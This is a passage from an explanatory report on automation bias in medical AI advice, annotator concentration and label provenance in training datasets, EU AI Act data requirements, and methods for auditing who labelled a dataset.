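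How much the individual doctor matters also depends on the task. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, describe a survey in which neurosurgeons estimated a patient's chance of functional recovery six months after a severe brain injury. The median estimate was 20%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. These surgeons had to predict an outcome, while HealthBench's graders only had to compare a text with a criterion. Differences in skill may also matter more when experts interpret images. *The logic of medical reasoning* quotes an estimate that differences in skill explain 44% of the variation in diagnostic decisions about pneumonia. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.4%, which is a share of all variation in the labels, including the differences between good and bad replies.

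Finally, the HealthBench analysis compared physicians' labels, not models trained on them. The Glasgow models, each trained on one consultant's 60 labels, agreed with each other even less than the consultants had. Models trained on the labels of two HealthBench physicians with similar pass rates could also be quite different if the physicians passed different replies.

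## What people do with skewed advice

Skewed advice does little harm if people notice the skew and allow for it, but they often don't. Researchers call it *automation bias* when people rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the decision. People may also start to give the same answers an adviser tends to give, which is harder to detect than a single bad decision.

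### An AI that had seen too much dengue

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects in an online experiment, in which 46 members of the UK public each judged 120 invented patients. The researchers first told them that colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue, a tropical disease spread by mosquitoes, is very rare in Europe. For each patient, participants saw the symptoms and chose one of the three diseases. Then they saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer.

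The advice for 60 of the patients came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The advice for the other 60 came from a model whose training data was about 90% dengue. Participants used the two models in random order and did not know how they differed.

The dengue-heavy model correctly diagnosed 95.0% of its own training cases but only 73.2% of separate cases spread evenly across the three diseases. For the balanced model, the figures were 82.8% and 81.9%. As with the invented repair archive, a developer who tested each model only on its own training data would have preferred the worse one. The researchers then picked 30 correct and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model to show to participants, so both AIs were right half the time and differed only in the pattern of their mistakes.

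To measure reliance, the researchers looked at cases where the participant's first answer and the AI's advice differed and one of them was right:

| Average share of cases | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's correct answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

The effect was large for accepting correct advice (r = 0.85, where 1 is the maximum) and moderate for resisting wrong advice (r = 0.40). Participants apparently noticed that something was wrong with the dengue-heavy AI. They overruled it more often and rejected most of its good advice too, but their answers still moved towards dengue.

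### Neglecting how rare a disease is

A *base rate* is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. *Base rate neglect* means giving this too little weight. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate it with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy women. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of having cancer, or about 7.5%, but many people, including physicians, answer 80%.

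In the experiment, symptoms that fit all three diseases should have led participants to answer "dengue" only rarely. The study's regression results imply these numbers of dengue answers for every common cold answer:

| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced AI | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Dengue-heavy AI | 0.70 | 1.10 |

The dengue-heavy AI also affected the first answers participants gave, before they saw its advice. The longer they used it, the more often they chose dengue in those answers. With the balanced AI, they chose dengue less often over time. The difference between these trends was statistically significant (odds ratio 1.23, p = 0.003). Von Felten and colleagues conclude that unbalanced advice increased base rate neglect and balanced advice reduced it.

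This conclusion is less secure than the findings on reliance, which the researchers had predicted. After the study began, they changed how they analysed base rates, and they acknowledge that other mental shortcuts could explain part of the pattern. The patients also came from data in which the three diseases were equally common, so anyone who followed the stated base rates would have missed most of the dengue cases. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that people drifted towards the answer the AI was biased towards than that their judgement got worse.

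The researchers created the skew in this experiment by discarding 95% of the cold and influenza cases, not by relying on a few annotators. But users see only the advice, so a similar drift is plausible whenever an adviser overuses one answer, whatever the reason. The adviser in the repair archive, which always names cause A, is an example. The result applies less well to a bias that affects only certain cases, such as a preference for chemotherapy in one type of patient, because there may be no obviously overused answer to make users suspicious.

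### Extreme doses in intensive care

Doctors in a more realistic setting rejected most of the bad advice they received. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and could then revise the doses. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and made four safe and two extreme over- or underdoses.

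The researchers then asked whether the doctors would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctors asked for a second opinion, which would probably have led them to stop the dose. When the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

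Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, and more experienced doctors stopped 83%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the senior doctors. A junior doctor working alone at night might not have that option.

The errors were meant to be recognisable. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, other doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of what was safe or unsafe. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made doctors look better at catching errors than they are.

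An adviser that had learned from one cautious consultant would be more likely to recommend slightly too little of a drug. This would be hard to notice, because the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. The doctors also changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing a recommendation. A small bias could therefore affect many doses without anyone considering any of them unsafe.

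### Oncologists outside their own field

Watson for Oncology's recommendations were usually plausible. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) tested how the recommendations influenced 13 oncologists at a cancer centre in New Jersey. Three specialised in breast cancer, and the other ten mainly treated other cancers. The oncologists read descriptions of breast cancer patients and chose treatments, then chose again after seeing Watson's options and data on how similar patients had been treated.

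| | Breast cancer specialists | Other oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with and without Watson | 78 | 339 |
| Matched a Watson option before seeing it | 89.7% | 75.5% |
| Matched a Watson option afterwards | 88.5% | 95.3% |
| Changed their decision | 6.4% | about 39% |

A treatment counted as a match if Watson listed it as "recommended" or "for consideration". McNamara and colleagues call the change among the non-specialists an improvement, but they measured agreement with Watson, not whether patients would have done better. Several of the researchers worked for IBM or for Cota, the company that supplied the patient data.

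Much of the change was probably an improvement. Working without Watson, the specialists had chosen one of its acceptable options in 87.9% of a larger set of decisions, so a non-specialist who followed Watson would usually have moved closer to a specialist's choice. The risk is in the remaining cases. For a 77-year-old woman with a small, early tumour, Watson recommended chemotherapy, while two of the specialists chose hormone treatment. The specialists did not change their minds in cases like this after seeing Watson's advice. A lung cancer doctor would have had much less reason to resist it, and the generalists in Ulaanbaatar followed nearly all of Watson's advice.

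Expertise may not help someone recognize skewed advice if they have the same preferences as the people who trained the system. One of the three specialists had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where Watson was trained. She chose Watson's "recommended" treatment in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for her two colleagues. With only three specialists, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1). But a doctor who had learned the hospital's habits would probably see them as good practice rather than bias.

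### Plausible errors and convincing sources

Even long experience in the right specialty offers limited protection when a wrong answer looks reasonable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell sharply:

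| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong mammogram category is easier to believe than an extreme noradrenaline dose, which may explain much of the difference from the intensive care study. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

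*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

Language models often cite documents. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations help 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer.

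The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the model's advice helped overall. But in 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions when no passage seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers came with convincing passages, so harder questions may account for part of the gap.

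In that study, the passages covered the right topic but could not really have supported a wrong answer. Advice drawn from selective documentation may be harder to challenge, because the source can contain exactly what the adviser claims. If a technician asks why a machine keeps stopping and the assistant cites five old tickets that list cause A, all five may be correct. Reading them would only make the technician more confident in that answer, because nobody wrote the tickets that would have listed cause B.

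Language model advice sometimes helps professionals without misleading many of them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a June 2026 study of difficult kidney cases, clinicians who used a model included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those who did not. Clinicians who used the model rarely abandoned a correct answer because of it. This is good evidence that accurate advice helps, but the trial did not test a model systematically biased toward certain diagnoses.

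### How accepted advice enters the next records

People at work often record the decisions they make after reading an AI's advice. If a developer later trains a model on those records, the earlier AI's mistakes can become training labels. The same can happen when iNaturalist users accept a wrong species name that the software suggested.

Suppose the company in the repair example persuades all ten technicians to record every job, while the old adviser, which always suggests A, is still in use. B is the true cause in 550 of 1,000 jobs, so a new adviser that learns to name the most frequent cause would answer B if the records were accurate. But in some B jobs, a busy technician replaces the whole unit, sees the machine run and records A because the adviser suggested it. If this happens in 55 of the 550 jobs, the records will contain 505 As and 495 Bs, and the new adviser will also always answer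 A.

Repairs have a partial safeguard against skewed advice, because a machine will stop again if the technician replaces only the wrong part. Medicine often lacks such a clear signal, because a patient who does badly on one reasonable treatment might have done just as badly on another.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured the first step of this loop in 16 Kenyan clinics, where most of the staff are clinical officers rather than physicians. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, they had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which staff had asked GPT-4o for advice. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these (58%) appeared fully or partly in the final patient record. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Staff acted on only about 22% of the advice that could have reduced a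 risk in their original notes.

The 58% may overstate the model's influence. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Those errors could have entered the record without any advice. Ten of the 37 cases also came from one reviewer, whose strictness may have affected the count.

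The same team's *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial, with 103 clinical officers, of a newer version that gave advice automatically and let staff copy parts of it into the patient's notes. In 1,000 consultations with a serious alert, staff followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Reviewers considered about 92% of this advice mostly or definitely safe, so ignoring good advice was again a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. The trial found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

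*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that a classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's input from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's output, but such a test could miss a small shift towards one diagnosis.

None of these studies trained a new model on the resulting records, and there appears to be no workplace study of the full loop, so the size of its effect is unknown.

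AI advice may also affect records that people later write without AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute in which participants sorted images in a simulated medical task. They could do the task well unaided and the AI's systematic errors were noticeable, but they copied the errors and kept making them after the AI was gone. Warning people about possible errors reduces this effect. The same paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. A company that switched off a biased adviser to collect fresh records might therefore still find some of the adviser's bias in those records.

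## What datasets disclose about who labelled them

A developer who wants to leave out labels that an earlier AI adviser influenced must know which labels those are. The labels themselves do not show this, so the developer needs *label provenance*, the record of who gave each label, when, and with what qualifications, instructions and tools. Several audits published in 2026 found that widely used datasets disclose little of it.

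### What to record for each label

Suppose three technicians label the same job in the repair archive. One of them, T07, says the fault had cause B, and the other two say cause A. The merged label is A, until a colleague takes the part to pieces and finds B. A full record of T07's label might look like this:

| Field | T07's record | Question it helps an auditor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | T07 | How many labels did each person supply? |
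| Qualification | Technician, 12 years on packing machines | Did the annotator know this kind of case? |
| Site | Northern plant | Which workplaces are missing? |
| Date | 14 March 2026 | Does the label predate a change in machines or practice? |
| Instructions | Fault guide, version 3 | Did everyone use the same definition of cause A? |
| Tool | Tablet form with a list of causes | Could the form have limited or steered the answer? |
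| AI suggestion | None shown | Did the annotator decide without an AI's help? |
| Original label | Cause B | Did annotators disagree before someone merged their labels? |
| Later change | T02 changed the merged label from A to B on 2 April after inspecting the part | Who corrected the dataset, and on what evidence? |

The most important detail to disclose is an identifier for the person who gave each label. Without it, nobody can tell whether 10,000 labels came from a hundred people or from two, or avoid splitting one person's labels between the training and test sets. The identifier must be the same on every label a person gives, but it doesn't have to be a name.

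Labeller identifiers are much less useful when a dataset doesn't also list each labeller's qualifications. Because qualifications were missing, nobody could test whether the senior Glasgow consultants gave better labels, and the researchers who analysed HealthBench had to guess each physician's specialty.

The field for AI suggestions can change how readers interpret a vote. If the two technicians who chose A had both seen the adviser suggest A, and T07 had not, the majority may just be the adviser's suggestion counted twice. The field also needs a separate "not known" entry, because a blank could mean either that no suggestion appeared or that nobody recorded whether one did.

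Dataset creators can easily forget to publish their labelling instructions because they already know what they meant. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, which researchers use to test programs that sort documents into 16 categories. The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach wrote their own, reviewed every page and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Some of those letters might be correctly labelled under a different definition, but nobody can settle this without the original instructions.

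The best reported model nevertheless matches 98.8% of the test labels. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, the model must have repeated the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the pages. This may be partly because about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

### From datasheets to records for each label

Researchers have proposed standard forms for describing datasets since at least 2018, when Emily Bender and Batya Friedman introduced *data statements* for language data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *datasheets* in 2021, with questions about a dataset's origin, collection, labelling and intended use. *Data cards* followed in 2022, and *BenchmarkCards*, which describe tests of AI models, appeared in 2025.

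These forms mostly describe a dataset as a whole, in free text. A datasheet might truthfully state that "board-certified radiologists" labelled the scans without giving their number, which could be two or forty. Some newer schemes are more specific. *TechOps* (2025) offers documentation templates built around the European Union's AI Act. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) proposes a format for medical images in which a small file accompanies each set of labels. The file has fields for the annotator's identity, credentials, specialty and institution, the tool used, the date, the time spent, and any review by a colleague. A program checks whether the required fields are present.

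VIDS covers much of the table above, but its provenance fields do not include the instructions. They record whether the labelling was manual, semi-automated or automated, which is less precise than recording what an AI suggested and when the annotator saw it.

### What four medical imaging datasets record

In April 2026, Muthu and Shalen scored four public datasets on 22 items. A dataset earned a full point for machine-readable information and half a point for information available only in another form, such as a description in a companion paper. Five of the items concerned provenance: the annotator's identity, their credentials, the tool, the date, and whether anyone had reviewed the label.

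| Dataset | Contents | Provenance (out of 5) | All items (out of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 chest CT scans with lung nodules marked by radiologists | 1.0 | 6.0 (27%) |
| BraTS | Brain MRI scans with tumours marked by experts | 0.5 | 8.5 (39%) |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that software took from radiologists' reports | 0 | 4.5 (20%) |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD) | 2,633 training cases for ten tasks | 0 | 6.5 (30%) |
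| Average | | 0.4 | 6.4 (29%) |

The overall figure of 29% is hard to interpret because Muthu and Shalen scored other people's datasets against a standard they had proposed. Several of the 22 points depend on the standard's own folder and file format conventions, which the makers of older datasets had no reason to follow. The average of 0.4 for provenance is more informative, since anyone who uses medical labels could reasonably ask who assigned them and when. Even the provenance items fit CheXpert poorly, because for that dataset it would be more useful to know who wrote each report and which version of the software processed it.

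Even a dataset that meets the standard may not identify individual annotators. A file passes if it gives an identifier or name for the annotator and either a date or a tool. Muthu and Shalen converted 100 of the LIDC-IDRI scans to their format. The radiologists are anonymous in the original dataset, so the new files list the annotator as "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel" and the date as 2004–2010. The converted dataset passes all 21 automatic checks, but it can't be used to count how many scans each radiologist read.

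Muthu and Shalen acknowledge this, and say the format is meant to make gaps visible rather than to certify quality. Someone who opens the files can see those gaps, but a hospital that saw only the word "passed" would probably assume too much about the quality.

The conversion also shows why original labels are worth keeping. Four radiologists read each scan, and the converted dataset includes a nodule only if at least two of them marked it. In 11 of the 100 scans, every marked nodule had been marked by just one radiologist, so these scans remain in the dataset with no labels. A developer who took the missing labels to mean healthy lungs would be contradicting at least one radiologist on each of these scans. The original LIDC-IDRI files keep each radiologist's markings, so a careful user can still find the ones that were left out.

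### What benchmarks and safety datasets leave out

Documentation for language and image datasets has similar gaps. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (October 2026), Nayeem and Rafiei reported on 11 text benchmarks, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine, and five collections of captioned images. Two reviewers read the public documentation for each. The documentation for nine of the 16 mentioned the annotators or said that there were none. No dataset provided details such as the annotators' expertise or country in a form that users could inspect, such as a column in the data.

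All 16 documented where their content came from, but none stated as clearly which people or settings the scores were supposed to represent. Nayeem and Rafiei give the example of a medical test built from professional examination questions. Its documentation may identify the examination without stating whether a high score means anything for clinicians in other kinds of healthcare. To judge annotator coverage, an auditor needs information about both the annotators and the intended users so that the two groups can be compared.

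Unstated conventions can also affect scores directly. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading comprehension test, and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time. The test's exact-match scoring accepted a third of the changed answers, though the margin of error is wide (8% to 64%). Only four of the 16 resources mentioned which such conventions they used.

Even when a dataset's makers disclose how they produced it, later descriptions can omit that information. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 20 datasets that developers can use to train or test models on harmful content in Hausa, Swahili and French. They split these by language into 25 parts and compared what people said about each part with the methods section of the dataset's paper and the released files.

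Some descriptions of TukaBench implied that native speakers wrote its African-language prompts. According to the methods section, the prompts were written in English, translated by machine, and then edited by native speakers. UbuntuGuard is often described as written by experts, but they wrote only the English material from which the rest was generated. One native speaker per language checked 20 samples of the translations. UbuntuGuard released its Hausa policy documents even though they scored 66.37 on its own measure of translation quality, below its threshold of 70.

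Much of the judgement about what is harmful in Hausa came from people writing in English, but a developer who relied on the short description would think it came from Hausa-speaking experts. A field recording where each prompt came from would have made this mistake harder to repeat.

Onuoha and colleagues also found that several Swahili datasets reuse the same tweets. One collection of 101,014 items combines three earlier datasets, and another dataset draws on the same three. Someone who treated these datasets as independent sources would overestimate how much Swahili text a model had learned from and how many people had written it.

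Only six of the 25 parts came with a figure for agreement between annotators in that language. The lowest was a kappa of 0.13, for Kenyan passages in XTREMESPEECH, whose makers had recruited local fact-checkers and published a full data statement. Publishing the figure makes the dataset look worse than those that report nothing, which gives other developers a reason not to publish theirs.

The audit has the same kind of weakness it describes, because one person judged each part. Onuoha and colleagues disclose this, and they wrote down the evidence for every judgement so others can check their work. They also reviewed the doubtful judgements together.

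### A dataset with one annotator that says so

Financial researcher Seyed Mosayeb Alam's *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) is a good example of candid disclosure. It introduces a dataset of 470 questions about venture-financing documents, such as what share of a company an investor owns. Alam discloses that a single annotator produced every answer, which is the highest possible annotator concentration, and explains the consequences.

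Since nobody else has read the documents and answered the questions, there is no figure for agreement between annotators. Alam adds that if the same annotator later repeats the work, readers should not mistake the result for agreement between two people. An automatic check confirms that the quotation supporting each answer appears in the source document and in the extract shown to the models, but cannot confirm that the answer is right.

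Alam also used the models to look for mistakes. If at least 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer and it contradicted the label, Alam reread the document. All seven questions flagged this way turned out to be ambiguous, so Alam excluded them. As Alam points out, the method cannot find a wrong label that every model reproduces. Language models could easily share an annotator's misreading of a common clause.

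These disclosures give other people a practical way to test the labels, though they don't make them more accurate. Each answer has a quotation and a pointer to the source, so a lawyer who doubts it can usually look it up. Alam also released 154 questions in random order without their labels, along with instructions and a scoring program, so that an independent expert can answer them and measure agreement with the original labels. Nobody had done so when the paper appeared in September 2026.

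IBM could have made a similar disclosure about Watson for Oncology, and its customers could then have asked their own oncologists to label a sample of the training cases.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's current text of *Article 10* of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test AI systems classed as high-risk. Developers must manage how they collect, annotate and label the data. They must also look for and counter biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system.

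Article 10's rule about place and setting would be relevant to a cancer adviser that learned from doctors in New York and gave advice in Copenhagen. The article also singles out biases that arise when a system's output influences its later input, as happens when technicians copy an adviser's suggestion into the next set of records.

Article 10 does not require an identifier for each annotator, a minimum number of annotators or a measure of their agreement. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a developer's technical documentation to include, where relevant, datasheets describing the provenance of the data and the "labelling procedures". A developer could plausibly satisfy this with a general description that leaves out how few people labelled the data.

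If a system does not involve training a model, Article 10 applies only to its test data. If an engineer wrote all the rules of an expert system after interviewing one specialist, the article would not cover the choice of specialist.

The duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

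| High-risk system | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older AI advice system with no record of who labelled its training data.

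Many advisers will fall outside these rules. The 2026 changes clarify that software intended only to assist users or optimise performance does not have a safety function. A program that suggests why a packing machine has stopped would probably not count as high-risk, unless its failure could endanger people or property. The European Union also removed machinery from the products to which Article 10 applies directly, and told the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

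The US Food and Drug Administration regulates AI medical devices. Muthu and Shalen report that its action plan for this software emphasises traceability and documentation throughout a product's life. Records of who labelled the reference cases, and how, would serve both aims.

### Privacy, surveillance and trade secrets

Annotators may not want strangers to know which labels they gave. A doctor could face criticism, or even a lawsuit, over a judgement made in a few seconds for a research project. Pseudonyms reduce this risk and barely hinder an audit, because an auditor can count labels or compare annotators without knowing their names.

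Other fields in a dataset's records can easily reveal who is behind a pseudonym. If a hospital has only one children's radiologist, the site and specialty identify that person. The developer can publish broader categories, such as the region instead of the hospital, and share the exact entries only with auditors who agree to confidentiality. This makes the public record less useful, but still much more useful than a record that lists only "a panel of radiologists".

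Information about annotators' ethnicity, religion or health needs more protection. An auditor might want it to check whether annotators from one group judge hate speech differently. The AI Act's new Article 4a allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not suffice. They must use safeguards such as pseudonyms, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These protections also make it difficult for an outsider to repeat the check.

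Concern for annotators' welfare can limit what a dataset's makers measure. At least one of the datasets that Onuoha and colleagues examined had no agreement figures because a second round of labelling would have exposed more people to abusive material. That is a good reason not to label everything twice, but the makers should still disclose who did the original labelling, since users need to know that nobody checked the labels.

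Surveillance by an employer is a more serious objection in workplaces, because the employer usually holds the key to the pseudonyms. A manager could use the records to find out who labels slowly or disagrees with colleagues most often. The VIDS format has a field for the minutes spent on each label. Technicians who expected this might write less, or copy the usual answer to avoid standing out, which would skew the archive further.

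A company can reduce this danger by giving the key to someone outside the technicians' line of management, leaving out unnecessary timings, and ruling out the use of the records in appraisals. Staff would have to believe the promise, so it would help to agree the rules with them before collecting anything. If they still refuse, team totals would show which sites supplied most of the labels, but not whether one person at a site wrote them all.

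Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Expert labels are expensive, and detailed instructions might help a competitor copy a product. Onuoha and colleagues had to leave out a dataset of video game chat from Ubisoft because the company had published its classifier but kept the data private.

Developers can reasonably object to publishing every label on grounds of secrecy, but this is a weak reason to withhold a summary. A developer can state how many experts supplied labels, what share came from the few who supplied the most, where the experts worked and how often they agreed, without revealing any individual case. Regulators and contracted auditors can examine the detailed records in confidence. Customers have good reason to want at least the summary, because an AI adviser that learned from two experts may be worth much less to them than one that learned from two hundred.

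## Measuring and correcting gaps in annotator coverage

If auditors know who supplied each label, they can check whether a few people's work distorts an AI system's advice. The audit described here has four steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. It uses the invented repair archive, in which two careful technicians wrote 200 of the 280 records. Arithmetic can correct some of the gaps it finds, but others need new records.

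### Counting the people behind the labels

The simplest measure of annotator concentration is the share of labels that came from the busiest contributors. In the archive, the top two technicians supplied 200 of 280 records, or 71%. This figure ignores how the others divided the rest. The *effective number of annotators* takes everyone into account:

effective number = 1 / Σp²

where p is one person's share of the labels and Σ means adding up over all the people. If ten people each supply a tenth of the labels, the effective number is 10. Suppose the careful technicians wrote 100 records each and their eight colleagues wrote 10 each. Then

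Σp² = 2 × (100/280)² + 8 × (10/280)² = 0.265,

and the effective number is about 3.8. The archive is about as concentrated as if four people had written equal shares. The work itself was not concentrated at all, because each of the ten technicians handled 100 jobs.

The effective number of annotators can be far below the headcount. CommonsenseQA had 132 writers, but the top five wrote 70% of the questions, so its effective number was at most about 10.

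Some researchers instead use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when almost everything comes from very few of the contributors. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports a value of 0.941 for the 6,654 speakers who recorded sentences for a public dataset of Pashto speech. The repair archive would score 0.51. The coefficient is less useful for spotting a very small group, because a dataset that two experts labelled in equal shares would score 0.

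None of these figures shows whether concentration did harm, because that depends on whether the busiest contributors differ from the others in ways that affect the answer.

### Comparing the records with the jobs

The next step is to find out which work the records cover. For this, the auditor needs a list of all jobs, including those that nobody wrote up. A dispatch schedule or the machines' own stoppage logs may provide one. Such a list will not contain the causes, but it usually shows the site and the machine. For the repair archive, the comparison might look like this:

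| Site and machines | Jobs | Records | Share on record | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, newer machines | 420 | 177 | 42% | 7 |
| North, older machines | 250 | 70 | 28% | 6 |
| South, newer machines | 240 | 27 | 11% | 4 |
| South, older machines, day shift | 60 | 6 | 10% | 1 |
| South, older machines, night shift | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A full table would have a column for each technician, but even this short one shows that the southern plant had a third of the jobs and only 12% of the records. One technician wrote all the records on its older machines, so the auditor can't separate that technician's habits from the machines' real faults. For the night shift, the adviser can only extrapolate from other jobs.

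*Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that could supplement the table. The *representation rate* is a group's number of records divided by that of the largest group. For older southern machines on the day shift, it is 6/177, or about 0.03. The rate doesn't account for the amount of work in each group, so a low rate may just mean that the group is small. *Data coverage* sets a minimum number of records for every group, which is useful because a model may need, say, 50 examples to learn about a type of machine, however rare the machine is.

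Site and machine type are crude categories, since two faults on the same machine can have little in common. *ONGOING* (Bolling and Kubler, 2025) instead maps technicians' experience from the text of their tickets. It uses about 50,000 tickets that some 100 technicians at a cutting-tool manufacturer resolved over five years. A language model turned each ticket into a list of 512 numbers representing its meaning, and a second program placed the tickets on a 100-by-100 grid, with similar tickets close together. Each technician has a copy of the grid. When they resolve a ticket, the value of the matching cell rises, and the values of neighbouring cells rise by less. The share of empty cells shows how narrow a technician's recorded experience is.

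To test the maps, Bolling and Kubler used them to recommend technicians for 55 new tickets. Staff who normally assign the work judged 41 of the recommendations pertinent. They judged only 17 pertinent when the program used experience by machine type instead, and seven when it used one overall score per technician. This suggests the maps contain useful detail, although the staff rated the recommendations, not how well the chosen technicians did the repairs.

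In an audit, a cell with tickets from only one technician would be a warning. But Bolling and Kubler warn that technicians may not report quick routine fixes, because the report would take longer than the repair, and that this skews the maps. An empty cell can therefore mean either that nobody knows about a fault or that everybody finds it too easy to write about.

Bolling and Kubler also scale each person's map from 0 to 1, to discourage managers from ranking staff. This protection is sensible, but it hides concentration because someone with 10 tickets can have the same peak as someone with 100. An auditor would need the original counts, preferably under pseudonyms.

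### Retraining without a contributor

A gap in coverage matters most when it changes the advice. An auditor can test for this by removing one major contributor's records, retraining the AI adviser and counting how many of its answers change on a fixed list of cases. An annotator-disjoint split also keeps a person's records out of training, but it measures accuracy against that person's own labels, which may be wrong.

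Some answers may change simply because there is less training data. The auditor should therefore also remove the same number of records at random and compare. Suppose each of the careful technicians recorded 80 jobs with cause A and 20 with cause B:

| Records removed | Remaining A | Remaining B | Adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 189 | 91 | A |
| One careful technician's | 109 | 71 | A |
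| Both careful technicians' | 29 | 51 | B |
| 200 at random | about 54 | about 26 | A |

Removing both technicians reverses every answer, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so an auditor who removed only one person at a time would conclude that no individual mattered. Auditors can catch this by also leaving out groups, such as everyone at one site or everyone who trained under the same person.

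Losing a dataset's largest group of annotators may harm a model less than losing a smaller group. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023) divided the people who had marked up historical document pages into four groups and trained a model without each group in turn. The model scored 44.1 out of 100 without the largest group, which had supplied 38.4% of the annotations, and between 42.4 and 43.1 without one of the others. The researchers suspect that the largest group was less precise. The difference may also be partly due to chance, because when they trained on five versions of another selection from the same dataset, the best score was 1.4 points above the average.

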